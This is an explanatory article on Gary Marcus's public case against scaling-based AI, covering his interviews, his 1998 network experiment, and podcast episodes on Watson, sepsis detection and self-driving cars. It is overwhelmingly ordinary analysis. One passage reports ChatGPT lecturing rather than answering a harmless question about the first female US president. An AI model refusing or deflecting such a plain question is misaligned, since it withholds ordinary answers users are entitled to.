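# Gary Marcus's interviews, podcasts and TED talk on AI: the arguments he made to general audiences

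## Who Gary Marcus is and where he made his case

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur, and one of the best-known critics of the way companies build artificial intelligence (AI). He is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University (NYU). Since 2019 he has taken his criticism to general audiences through podcasts, television interviews and a TED talk.

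### From children's verbs to neural networks

Marcus came to his view of AI through research on child language. In a 2026 World Science Festival interview, *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*, he told the physicist Brian Greene that his doctorate dealt with how children learn the English past tense. Working with the psychologist Steven Pinker, he wrote scripts that searched transcripts of conversations between parents and children for errors such as "breaked" and "goed". He found that the children got their verbs right about 96 percent of the time, although some theorists had supposed that children made these errors all the time. Adults had noticed the mistakes and overlooked the correct verbs.

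He also compared the children with neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. When a network is trained on pairs such as "walk" and "walked", the training procedure shifts the connections a little after each wrong answer until the network produces the right endings, without anyone programming in the rule "add -ed". Another researcher had shown that such networks also overgeneralize, and had concluded that they learn as children do. Marcus thought the resemblance did not hold in detail. The networks depended heavily on similarity to verbs they had been trained on, while people will put the regular ending on almost anything, even a politician's surname, as in Pinker's example of Yeltsin having "out-Gorbacheved" Gorbachev.

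In 1998 Marcus tested a simple version of the problem. He trained a network to return binary numbers unchanged, using only numbers that ended in the same digit. The network mostly handled new numbers with that ending but failed on numbers that ended in the other digit, although the task was the same. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he concluded that a humanlike mind needs symbols as well as networks, and he has held that view ever since. The networks in the experiment were tiny by today's standards, so the result alone does not show what current systems can do, but Marcus maintains that they have the same weakness.

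Outside the university, Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016. By the time of his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Gary Marcus*, he had started a second company, Robust AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In 2019 he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *Rebooting AI*, which describes the kind of AI they would prefer. Marcus criticizes AI as someone who has built it and run experiments on neural networks himself, but he also has a long personal investment in an alternative.

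### The terms of the dispute

Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, each feeding the next. In a program that recognizes photographs, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to whole faces. The method became popular around 2012, when graphics chips let researchers train networks on much more data, and today's leading AI is based on it.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the bottle is full of", it assigns a probability to each possible continuation, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Marcus described to Greene a much older and cruder version, which counts which words follow which in a body of English and generates new text from those counts. Counts of word pairs are enough to produce text recognizable as English, and counts of seven-word strings produce text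 that looks very good.

Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions, and this later training has become more important, as the journalist Garrison Lovely describes in *Why Deep Learning Hasn’t Hit a Wall* (2026). Since late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, companies have released "reasoning" models that work through a problem on an internal scratchpad before they answer. Developers train these models by rewarding concrete results, such as solving a math problem or repairing a software bug. "It predicts the next word" is therefore a fair description of how an LLM's training begins and how it produces text, but it omits much of what the training now rewards.

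A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces as if it were fact. For example, a chatbot might recommend a book that doesn't exist and name its author and publisher. This can happen because the model predicts a plausible continuation of the request, which doesn't have to be true.

Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, more computing power and more connections. The step from word pairs to seven-word strings is a small example of the effect of more data. Marcus accepts that scaling makes models better at approximating how people use words. He rejects the stronger claim that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. A computer that can only play chess is very far from AGI, because an ordinary person can also learn cooking and dancing. Marcus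 likes to mock extrapolation from past gains by retelling a joke about a father who expects his baby to weigh a trillion pounds by college because it doubled its weight in a month.

Symbolic AI is built from explicit rules, variables and logical operations, as ordinary computer programs are. "Take any verb and add -ed" is a symbolic rule. "Any verb" works as a variable, so the rule applies even to newly invented verbs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a current example, a puzzle solver called AlexNot that contains no neural network. It scored 13.33 percent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few examples. Each puzzle cost a few thousandths of a cent. Case and Danger then paired AlexNot with a leading neural system and report that the pair did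 better than either program alone.

Marcus recommends neurosymbolic, or hybrid, systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic parts. "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own," he wrote in a 2022 essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, in a passage that Justin Hendrix quoted when he interviewed Marcus for *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*. Marcus uses the term "neurosymbolic" broadly. He told Greene that the most impressive AI he had seen was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and he counted it as neurosymbolic because the LLM is surrounded by a "harness" of conventional software, such as loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. By this definition, almost any LLM with software tools attached is a hybrid, which makes his recommendation easier to vindicate but less informative about what to build.

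A world model, the last term and the one closest to the center of his criticism, is an internal representation of what exists, how it behaves and what is true now, which a system can consult and update. In chess the world model is little more than the board, the pieces and the history of the moves, and programmers can write it by hand. Marcus's children formed a richer one from Harry Potter. They knew that people could fly on broomsticks only in that world, and they could reason about what followed from that. He told Greene that researchers do not really know how to get AI to form such a model from a new book, film or game. Later in the year he saw at least a partial exception. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that OpenAI's new model built explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar puzzle environments, and said the key unknown was how robust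 this ability is.

### The appearances

The earliest of the long interviews came out on October 3, 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Lex Fridman, who interviews scientists and engineers, released the 85-minute conversation as episode 43 of his show, then called the Artificial Intelligence podcast. The occasion was the recent publication of *Rebooting AI*. Fridman was a sympathetic host, but he told listeners he would sometimes play devil's advocate, and he spent much of the conversation defending deep learning against Marcus.

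AI was no longer a specialist subject when Marcus appeared on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023). The episode is dated January 6, 2023, five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lasts about 70 minutes. Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, wanted to include a skeptical view amid the excitement. Many of his listeners would already have seen the chatbot explain, in the style of the King James Bible, how to get a sandwich out of a VCR. Unlike Fridman's audience, they could test Marcus's claims on ChatGPT themselves.

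Marcus then gave a shorter version of this case in a talk, *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), at TED2023 in Vancouver in April. TED put the video online on May 12. It runs 14 minutes, with questions at the end from Chris Anderson, the head of TED, and has more than 1.5 million views on TED's site. Vox Populi, a web magazine of poetry and politics, reposted it in June. Four days after the video's release, Marcus testified at a congressional hearing on AI with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery of IBM.

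He opened *The Race to Control AI* with a recording from that hearing. It was the eighth and final episode of *Humans vs. Machines*, a series he hosted as the fourth season of the Aventine Research Institute's podcast. The institute released a trailer in March 2023, and in early May the series ranked sixth on Apple's chart of technology podcasts. In the series, Marcus mostly asked questions of engineers, scientists, philosophers and journalists, and he used AI's earlier breakthroughs and failures as evidence about its future.

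In 2026 Marcus was again in demand, this time mainly as a voice for regulation. His hour with Greene was the year's most technical interview. On September 29, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Geoff Bennett interviewed him for PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Six days later, in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, Moriarty (2026) reported for Fox Business that Marcus had warned that AI will lead to deaths and that the White House's safety frameworks are insufficient. On November 12 he talked about money on CNBC. The next day, in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus wrote that the AI investment bubble seemed to be bursting, and admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

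### What he objects to, and what he does not

Marcus told Fridman in 2019 that human-level AI would arrive "at some point", and that it would take over much tedious and dangerous work and leave people to find meaning in creative expression. But he thought progress was roughly linear, and in some areas close to zero, rather than exponential, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil believed.

Klein pointed out in his notes to the 2023 episode for New York Times Opinion that Marcus is not "anti-A.I." and has founded AI companies. The biologist Deric Bownds posted extracts from the transcript in MindBlog's *A skeptical take on the AI revolution* (2023). He wrote that Marcus thinks AI is possible and desirable, but that systems that do not understand their own output will not work out as people hope. In the trailer that opens Aventine's *Humans vs Machines with Gary Marcus*, Marcus says he believes in AI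 but "we need to change course".

His warnings also differ from those of people who expect AI to wipe out humanity. When Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television in September 2026 that the human species might not survive the next five years, Marcus responded with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026). He expects superintelligent machines eventually, but he does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will be soon, and he says he has never seen a careful account of how they would kill everyone. He blames talk of extinction for making the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors respond by giving them more money. He is concerned with harms he considers already real, which he attributes to companies that carelessly release unreliable systems and governments that let them.

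Marcus makes three arguments across these appearances. The first is that predicting text is not understanding, so a system without a world model cannot be trusted to get its facts right, however fluent it becomes. The second is that AI's promoters have promised too much for about seventy years, which is a reason to doubt their current promises. The third is political and builds on the first. Marcus argues that because LLMs have no mechanism for checking whether their output is true, anyone can use them to produce misinformation in bulk. He also argues that unreliable AI in wide use is dangerous enough to need an International Agency for AI, a global, neutral, nonprofit body that he proposed in 2023.

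## The argument that predicting text is not understanding

Marcus's central argument is that a program that predicts text learns which words go together, but understanding also takes a world model, because a reader has to represent the things the words refer to. More data makes the program better at imitating language, but he does not think it supplies the world model. He therefore expects these systems to keep producing false statements however fluent they become, and concludes that AI needs symbolic parts to keep track of facts and reason about them.

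Few people dispute Marcus's description of how the training starts. People mostly disagree about whether a network that gets good enough at predicting text will build a world model anyway, because one would help it predict. Marcus told three interviewers between 2019 and 2026 that it won't, and the systems changed a great deal over that period.

### Bottles, thirst and the game of Go

Marcus's main example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019 was a bottle of water. People know that bottles hold water, that drinking quenches thirst and that nobody wants to dehydrate. They use this knowledge to follow stories. For example, they understand that a character who is running out of water will act because of it, even if the author never says so. Marcus said a computer without such background knowledge can't understand a film or a book.

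Marcus thought deep learning picked up something shallower than understanding. A network may learn that bottles and bottle caps occur together in its data without learning that the thread on the cap fits the thread on the bottle, so that tightening the cap makes a seal. Similarly, he said that programs that learn the video game Breakout from its pixels fail if someone moves the paddle a few pixels, because they have no representation of a paddle, a ball or a wall.

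Fridman asked Marcus whether he saw more magic in AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. Marcus said Go is a closed problem. The board has 361 points, and the rules haven't changed in about 2,500 years. In reading, the next sentence could be anything. He called reading "completely outside the current technology" and said DeepMind had got much less from the same kinds of techniques when it applied them to language.

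Fridman objected that language is much closer to Go than to the physical world, since the possible sentences are vast in number but far more constrained than what can happen in a room. Marcus agreed in part, since the word "on" covers endless positions of a bottle on a table, and grammar limits what people say. But he added that speakers can extend sentences forever (you think that I think there's water on the table, your mother thinks that you think so, and so on), and that many sentences make sense only to someone with a rich model of the physical world.

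Fridman's objection has held up better than Marcus's answer. Within a few years, networks trained on text could summarize a document and answer questions about it, which is reading by most everyday standards. Marcus can reply that a system may do this without understanding the document. That position is consistent, but it means good performance on ordinary reading tasks no longer counts against him, and he needs a different test.

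Marcus acknowledged that the symbolic alternative wasn't ready. His coauthor Ernest Davis had spent about three months getting the logical statements right for a paper on what a container is. In *Rebooting AI*, the two begin their chapter on common sense by criticizing the symbolic tools they favor. A hierarchy of categories lets a program infer that a bottle shouldn't have a hole in it, because a bottle is a vessel, but it doesn't help explain why a cheese grater has sharp holes and a handle on top. Marcus understood why people would rather show a network thousands of videos of containers, but he had never seen that work robustly. He recommended deep learning for recognizing the bottle and something closer to handwritten rules for working out what a bottle does.

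Fridman then asked whether networks might already form powerful abstractions that people can't read. Marcus called the question astute but said the answer was "at least partly no." He cited his 1998 experiment as evidence.

### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, was arguing against the view that networks of simple units can explain the mind without any symbols or rules. He built networks with ten inputs, ten outputs and a layer of ten "hidden" units between them, and trained them to return a binary number unchanged. A network that practiced on all 1,024 possible inputs mastered the task. A network that practiced only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, failed on the odd ones. Given a row of 1s, it returned the same row with a 0 at the end. Marcus varied the learning rate, the number of hidden units and layers, and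 the order of the examples, and none of it helped. (He told Brian Greene in 2026 that he had trained the network on odd numbers. That was a slip, and he had the example right when he described it to Fridman.)

Four-digit numbers are enough to show why this happens. Suppose the network practices on 0010, 0100, 0110, 1000, 1010, 1100 and 1110. Each output is a number between 0 and 1. After every example, the training procedure adjusts each connection leading into an output by this rule:

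change = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending unit

error signal = (target − output) × output × (1 − output)

Suppose all the outputs start at 0.5 and the example is 1010. The first output should be 1, so its error signal is (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the procedure strengthens the connections that were feeding it. The last output should be 0, so its error signal is −0.125, and the procedure weakens its connections. On the next example, 0110, the first output should be 0. Its target changes with the first input, so it has to learn to follow that input. The last output's target is 0 in every example, so the procedure only ever pushes it down, and it learns to stay off whatever the input is.

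The rule for adjusting the last output's connections contains no term for the other outputs, so the other three can learn to copy without affecting it. The last input is 0 in every training example, so the connections leaving it never change from their random starting values. When someone enters 1111, the network outputs 1110.

The network's answer fit everything it had seen, since the last digit had never been 1, and Marcus did not call it stupid. But the adults he tested informally all copied the whole number, because they saw a relationship that holds for any digit. To check whether broader experience would help, he taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, and then taught it to reverse the digits using only even numbers. It still could not reverse odd numbers.

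Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist who had designed one of the networks Marcus criticized, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He argued that the failure was real but narrow, and that animals share it. A cat that grows up without seeing horizontal stripes does not develop neurons that respond to them. People seem to do better in experiments like Marcus's because they have encountered the relevant features many times outside the laboratory.

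Elman thought the more important question was whether a network can use a familiar word in a new position. He trained one to predict the next word in sentences where "boy" never appeared as a direct object. Early in training, the network did not predict "boy" after "the girl talks to." After 10,000 training steps it did, because "boy" was otherwise used like the other words for people. In this small case, prediction alone produced something like a grammatical category. Marcus had run a similar test and thought such networks got the right answer for the wrong reason, by assigning a new phrase to a familiar category. That method can't work for copying, where each new input needs its own new output.

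Other critics suggested networks that can copy any number. One design moves one small network along the digits, copying them one at a time. Another represents the whole number as the activity of one unit and passes it unchanged to the output. Marcus agreed that both would work, but he counted them as symbol manipulation because they follow the same steps as a computer's copy instruction.

So the experiment shows that networks whose outputs learn separately won't learn to copy digits they haven't practiced on, not that neural networks can't copy. Today's language models reuse the same learned connections at every position in a text, much as the sliding design does, so the 1998 proof doesn't directly apply to them. Marcus conceded to Fridman that "you could fudge a solution" to this particular problem. He insisted that the general problem remained, but that claim needs evidence from newer systems.

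### "The king of pastiche"

Marcus made the argument again, this time about ChatGPT, to Ezra Klein in January 2023. In the extracts that MindBlog published, he calls the system underneath it "the king of pastiche." He said that, to a first approximation, the system cuts and pastes. It finds A followed by B in its data, then joins something similar to A with something similar to B. He thought this explained both the cool poems and the errors, since the system doesn't fully understand what connects A and B.

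Klein asked whether people are any different. He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist concept of emptiness, which he doesn't really understand, he would average out what he had read and put it in his own words. Marcus replied that people have an internal model of something in the world for many, though not all, of the things they talk about. He said he was building a model of Klein as they talked and trying to keep it up to date.

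This is a good answer, but saying "not all" concedes a lot. If people sometimes talk fluently without a model, one can't tell from a fluent or shallow answer whether a speaker has one at all. One would have to see whether the speaker can take in a new fact and draw the right consequences from it.

Klein also quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had described a person as energy flowing through a neural network. Marcus said that was true in some sense, but that evolution had carefully structured the brain into about 150 areas, while OpenAI's networks were relatively unstructured. He called it "mysticism" to think that the same systems with more data would reach general intelligence. Larger networks came closer to the sound of language, he said, but "we're not actually making that much progress on truth," because the systems were only autocompleting people's sentences.

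Marcus had an earlier version of this dispute in 2022 with the blogger Scott Alexander, who pointed out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists. Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given question correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

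The day after the Klein episode, someone who used OpenAI's models professionally answered it point by point on Twitter, objecting mainly that Marcus was describing the GPT-3 of 2020. OpenAI had since begun training models on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Raters preferred the output of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths in a network) to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training took less than 2 percent as much computing power as the initial training. The thread's author also expected truthfulness to improve as a by-product, since wrong answers aren't useful and raters mark them down.

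The thread also disputed one of Marcus's examples. When asked the gender of the first female US president, ChatGPT had lectured instead of answering. Marcus took this as a sign that it didn't understand the world. But another OpenAI model, without ChatGPT's additional training in how to converse, answered the question easily, so ChatGPT's failure more likely came from what it had learned about sensitive topics.

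The thread was right that "autocomplete" was already an outdated description of the training. But the result about model size damages Marcus's argument less than it seems to. If raters can prefer a model less than a hundredth of the size, then size was not what mattered most, which was half of his point. The result also does not show whether the model's answers are true, because raters may prefer a confident false answer that they cannot check.

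### Klein changes his mind

By early 2025, two years after saying that the models' output had "no real relationship to the truth," Klein had become much less skeptical. He devoted an episode with Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, to the view that AGI was coming soon. He cited what people in industry and government were telling him and a good experience with Deep Research, an AI tool that writes reports.

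In *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus put the chance of AGI within two to three years at "almost zero." He listed abilities he considered necessary and still missing: reliably applying abstractions to cases unlike the training examples, reasoning with those abstractions, keeping track of individuals and their properties without hallucinating, and understanding complex sentences. He had made the same list in *The Algebraic Mind* in 2001, and wrote that nobody had since found a principled solution to any of these problems.

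His best evidence was a study of multiplication, which is close to a modern version of the odd-number test. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed to multiply long numbers, such as 20 digits by 19 digits, which a good scientific calculator handles without error. Marcus chose arithmetic because companies keep their training data secret, so it is usually hard to tell whether a model has generalized or is repeating something it has seen. In a footnote he acknowledged some progress, since the larger o1 beat the older GPT-4o on the same task.

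His AGI forecast runs until early 2028 at the latest. Klein has moved further toward the opposite view. The description of The Ezra Klein Show's *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026) calls the release of agents such as Claude Code "a new pivot point," but adds that nobody yet knows whether they make users meaningfully more productive.

### Harnesses, chess and mathematics

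When Marcus talked to Greene for the World Science Festival in spring 2026, he no longer said that progress had been small. He said that most of the progress in the previous couple of years had come from the symbolic "harness" rather than from scaling. He calls Claude Code neurosymbolic because of its harness, which can split a task into smaller problems and hand each one to the model. Splitting a problem into parts is a classic symbolic technique.

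Marcus still thought the language model inside was unreliable about facts. The actor Harry Shearer, who was born in Los Angeles, had sent him a ChatGPT biography that called Shearer British. Marcus said that was not a bad guess for a comedian and voice actor of that kind, but that anyone can look up the answer. Greene replied that ChatGPT used to tell him he was married to the opera singer Renée Fleming and no longer did. Marcus said such errors still happen and cited a figure of 92 percent for the honesty of Anthropic's Claude, which leaves 8 percent. When Greene asked what the figure had been two years earlier, Marcus didn't know. Without that earlier figure, the 8 percent is evidence that errors remain, but it doesn't support his claim that progress has stalled.

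Marcus used chess to argue that language models lack a world model. The models have been trained on the rules and a great many games, yet he said they make illegal moves, and that a chess cartridge for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, can beat ChatGPT. Illegal moves are good evidence, because a player with an accurate picture of the board should rarely attempt them. But he didn't say which version of ChatGPT had lost or how often the illegal moves occur. A model that makes one illegal move in every few hundred is keeping track of the board most of the time. The example is better evidence that the models have an unreliable world model than that they have none, and it doesn't show how later models play.

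Greene gave Marcus a harder case, a physics problem about universes with extra dimensions that Greene and his colleagues had solved but not yet published. Greene had given the problem to ChatGPT and guided it as he would a graduate student. Within about half an hour, ChatGPT had more or less reached their answer. Marcus pointed out that Greene had steered it. He had heard more and more physicists say they used AI as a kind of apprentice, but he had "not seen a lot of good results" on discoveries that AI made autonomously.

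Greene compared the task to working out what follows from flying broomsticks in Harry Potter, since ChatGPT had to reason from the rules of an unfamiliar world. Marcus questioned how well it had absorbed those rules, but he called that an empirical question. Greene gave ChatGPT the problem before releasing his paper, so it can't have copied the answer from the paper, but his guidance may have helped more than he realized.

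Greene also brought up the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students in which AI systems had done very well. Marcus gave symbolic software much of the credit. One successful DeepMind system combined generative AI with theorem provers, which are symbolic programs. Marcus strongly suspected that companies were also using Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, to produce training data and perhaps to test solutions.

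But a proof checker can only accept or reject a proof, so something has to come up with the idea first. Likewise, something has to write a program before Python can run it. Marcus told Greene about an Apple study in which language models that weren't allowed to write code could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, up to a certain size, but failed on slightly larger versions. He took this as proof that they lacked the general rule. But a model that can write a correct program for a puzzle of any size has stated the general rule, even if it can't carry out every step itself. The 2023 thread, defending language models, had already proposed that they write code to fix their bad arithmetic. Marcus now presents this as a concession to symbolic AI.

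The broad form of Marcus's thesis is hard to refute because he says a system lacks a world model when it fails, and can usually credit conventional software working alongside it when it succeeds. He reasoned similarly in 1998, when he classified the networks that could copy any number as symbolic, but he was stricter then. A network counted only if it made the same predictions as a symbolic procedure and went through the same intermediate steps. He has no comparable standard for harnesses, the software built around a model. One could get closer to an answer by testing the same model on the same problems with and without its tools, and by checking which part of the system produced the solution.

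Marcus also made a narrower, testable prediction to Greene. He said AI does best in areas such as mathematics and coding, where software can generate endless practice problems and check the answers, and that success there doesn't mean it can make good inferences about a war or a new product. The Olympiad results and the success of Claude Code fit that pattern. If models become equally good at questions that software can't check, his explanation will no longer account for their success.

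## Humans vs. Machines: the argument from AI's past promises

Marcus gives a short version of his second argument, the one from AI's past promises, in MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations*, where he says that all-purpose AI systems "have been promised for six decades" and still haven't arrived. He had eight episodes of the podcast *Humans vs. Machines* to make the case.

### How the series works

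In each of the first four episodes, Marcus takes a claim about what AI could do or would soon do, and lets the people who built the system or reported on it tell the story. He then asks why success on a bounded task did or didn't carry over to the open world. Unlike a quiz question, which has one right answer, a hospital ward or a city street keeps producing situations nobody planned for. The later episodes are mostly about AI's effects on society.

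| Episode | Guests |
|---|---|
| 1. And the winner is…Watson! | David Ferrucci, who led IBM's Watson team; Ken Jennings, *Jeopardy!* champion |
| 2. How IBM's Big Bet Failed | Ari Caroline, formerly of Memorial Sloan Kettering; Casey Ross of STAT News; Isaac Kohane of Harvard; Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health; Ferrucci again |
| 3. What Happens When AI Takes The Wheel? | Cade Metz of *The New York Times*; Missy Cummings, former federal road safety adviser |
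| 4. Can AI Make You Laugh? | Naomi Saphra, AI researcher and comedian; Bob Mankoff, former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*; Yejin Choi, computer scientist |
| 5. How AI Will Turbocharge Misinformation | Pranshu Verma and Will Oremus of *The Washington Post*; Rumman Chowdhury, formerly of Twitter |
| 6. AI Took My Career! | Amy Winter, concept artist; Brian Merchant, technology columnist; Erik Brynjolfsson, economist |
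| 7. When Bots Become Our Friends | Blake Lemoine, former Google engineer; Eugenia Kuyda, head of Replika; Anna Oakes, podcast producer; Paul Bloom, psychologist |
| 8. The Race to Control AI | Alondra Nelson, former White House science official; Brian Christian, author |

In Aventine's trailer, Metz explains why companies keep making these promises. Once one Silicon Valley company says a technology is close, the others have to say so too to attract money and talent, even if they know it won't happen soon. This is a better reason for doubt than a list of failures. If companies would make the same announcement whether or not the technology was close, listeners can learn very little from it. But they can't conclude that the technology is far away, either.

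Marcus has also misjudged the public. In his 2026 World Science Festival interview, he admitted that he hadn't expected ChatGPT to become so popular. He had underestimated the "ELIZA effect", people's tendency to credit a simple program with intelligence. The effect is named after a 1960s chatbot that matched keywords. Lemoine, a guest on the seventh episode, believed that a Google chatbot had feelings. In the 2026 interview, Marcus called the idea that current language models might be even slightly conscious "absolutely ludicrous".

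### How Watson won

In 2004 Charles Lickel, an IBM executive, saw everyone in a restaurant bar watching Jennings on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* during his 74-game winning streak. An IBM computer had already beaten the world chess champion, and Lickel wondered whether one could win at *Jeopardy!* too. Ferrucci took on the project when nobody else wanted it. In Aventine's *And the winner is…Watson!*, Ferrucci explains how the system worked, using a clue that asked for the liquid that cushions a cell's nucleus.

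Watson first broke the clue into parts and estimated what kind of thing the answer was, in this case a liquid. It then searched its stored documents and produced up to a thousand candidates, among them "organelle", "blood" and "cytoplasm", the correct answer. Other components gathered evidence for each candidate and scored it, and machine learning on data from past games determined the weight of each score. Watson then ranked the candidates and gave each a confidence level. Ferrucci says his team had in effect turned an open-ended question into a multiple-choice one.

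The confidence levels mattered because a wrong answer costs a player money, so a good player has to know when not to buzz in. Ferrucci thought Watson needed to get a little over 70 percent of its answers right to compete with Jennings. Partway through the project, a colleague sorted the test questions by date and found that performance dropped by 10 percent on those written after the mid-1980s. The show's writers had changed their style, and the drop was enough to make Watson uncompetitive until the team dealt with it.

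In the January 2011 match, Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Brad Rutter, another champion, with $21,600. The match was closer than the scores suggest. Ferrucci had put Watson's chance of losing at 25 to 28 percent, and Jennings led late in the last game, until Watson picked a clue on which a player may bet everything. IBM's tests on decades of past games were better evidence of Watson's skill than the televised win.

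Watson's best-known mistake was answering "Toronto" in the category "US Cities". The right answer, Chicago, was second on its list. Players have to answer in the final round, but Watson's confidence was low and it bet only $947. Marcus thought the system had worked more or less as designed. Jennings was less comfortable because a weak human player wouldn't make that kind of mistake, and he thought that difference would matter if a machine were driving a car.

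### A prediction Marcus got wrong

Marcus told Greene in 2026 that he had expected Watson to lose. He thought winning at *Jeopardy!* required language and inference, which made it very different from chess. Watson's win surprised him and drew him back into AI, and he later decided the quiz had been easier than it looked. By his account, 99 percent of the answers are titles of Wikipedia pages, so Watson only had to find the nearest page. He said the figure came from one of Ferrucci's papers.

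The IBM team's papers support the general idea. Chu-Carroll and Fan's *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering* describes how to use Wikipedia to find candidate answers without first identifying the type of answer. *Finding needles in the haystack*, by Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, explains that the team tailored its searches to the characteristics of each source and left scoring and ranking for later. Marcus gave the 99 percent figure in conversation, so it is safer to treat it as approximate.

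Even if nearly every *Jeopardy!* answer is the title of a Wikipedia page, finding the right page was most of the work. According to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson makes it official*, at the time of the match Google's first result contained the answer to a question 66 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for Wikipedia. Average contestants got 60 percent right, and Jennings got 79 percent.

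Marcus wrongly assumed that a task that requires understanding in people must also require it in a machine. Watson's admirers made the same assumption when they took its victory as a sign that it could do much more. A demonstration is strong evidence of a general ability only if a system without that ability would probably have failed.

### From the quiz to the cancer ward

IBM next wanted Watson to read a patient's records along with the medical literature and produce a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In Aventine's *How IBM's Big Bet Failed*, Caroline describes what happened at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer center in New York. He had expected a joint research project but instead dealt with people from IBM's corporate side, who wanted patient data and doctors' time.

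Watson handled free-text notes badly, and these held the most useful information. Electronic medical records are mainly for billing, so a diagnosis code for breast cancer may give the extent of the disease. But a doctor choosing a treatment also wants to know whether the cancer is HER2-positive, meaning that it carries a particular biological marker, and doctors record that in the notes. Caroline says that Watson made recommendations even when it had too little information, and that it was "frequently wrong." The cancer system had no safeguard comparable to the one on television, where Watson didn't buzz in when its confidence was low.

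A second project, at the MD Anderson cancer center in Texas, also failed. Ross recalled that its budget grew from thirty-something million dollars to about $62 million. He reported in September 2017 that hospitals were struggling to apply Watson to their own patients and that few in the United States or Europe had bought it. IBM employees then sent him internal documents, some of which described unsafe recommendations. He never found a case where a patient was harmed, and doctors always made the final decisions. In January 2022 IBM announced it was selling much of what remained of the business. The company didn't respond to Marcus's request for comment, so listeners hear mainly from critics and disappointed partners.

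Marcus thinks IBM's biggest mistake was to believe that one technology would suit every problem. *Jeopardy!* was mainly about memory, he says, while doctors also have to reason about cases they haven't seen before. Ferrucci agreed. After his father had a cardiac arrest, he said, a young doctor asked him to sign a do-not-resuscitate order because 98 percent of similar patients were brain dead. Ferrucci demanded evidence specific to his father, who turned out to have no brain damage. Ferrucci was right to ask, but the story doesn't show that the statistic was wrong, since it implied that 2 percent of similar patients weren't brain dead.

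Kohane gave a better example of what can go wrong with medical data. Among white men aged 50 to 65 with a low white blood cell count, he said, 53 percent of those tested at 3 a.m. died within three years, compared with less than 3 percent of those tested at 3 p.m. People who have blood drawn at 3 a.m. are usually in the hospital and very ill. A program could use the time of the test to predict deaths quite accurately, but that wouldn't help doctors decide how to treat anyone.

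Caroline and Kohane also blamed the way IBM ran the project. Kohane said the company did a poor job of preparing the data, which is about 80 percent of the work in machine learning. Caroline thought the technology would have had real potential if IBM had been willing to do the research. If they are right, Watson failed partly because of poor management, and its failure is weaker evidence of AI's limits than Marcus suggests.

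### The slower hospital project

Marcus contrasts Watson with a system that Saria built to detect sepsis. Sepsis is the body's overreaction to infection, and it kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States. The system monitors records, symptoms and lab results, and sends an alert through the hospital's own software when a patient may have sepsis. Saria started with the problem that had troubled Caroline. Billing codes are a poor guide to who had sepsis, so Saria's team had to find better labels before it could train or test anything. The team then had to make the system work with the sparse data of an emergency department and win the trust of busy staff.

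In a two-year study at five hospitals, the system identified 82 percent of sepsis cases, and staff paid attention to 89 percent of its alerts. Patients got antibiotics almost two hours sooner, and the team estimated that deaths fell by about 18 percent. Marcus noted that the trial wasn't randomized. Differences between the patients could therefore account for some of the benefit. Saria also runs a company that works on such systems. Marcus added that false alarms are a serious problem for systems like this, but he gave no figure for this one.

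### Driverless cars

Marcus had doubted for years that more data would solve autonomous driving. In an earlier interview published by Packt, he said that a system might reach 99.99 percent accuracy in Manhattan and still be much worse than a human driver. He worried most about edge cases, situations that are rare or absent in the training data. A person who comes across a parade can work out that it's best to stop and wait, while a program may not recognize the parade.

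According to Aventine's summary of the 2023 episode, "a true driverless experience still remains out of reach" and removing humans puts everyone on the road at risk. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, Marcus repeats what Metz told him on the show, that every "self-driving" vehicle on public roads had either a safety driver aboard or someone watching remotely who could help. California had just let Cruise and Waymo operate around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week, one car had got stuck in wet concrete and ten others had stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control center.

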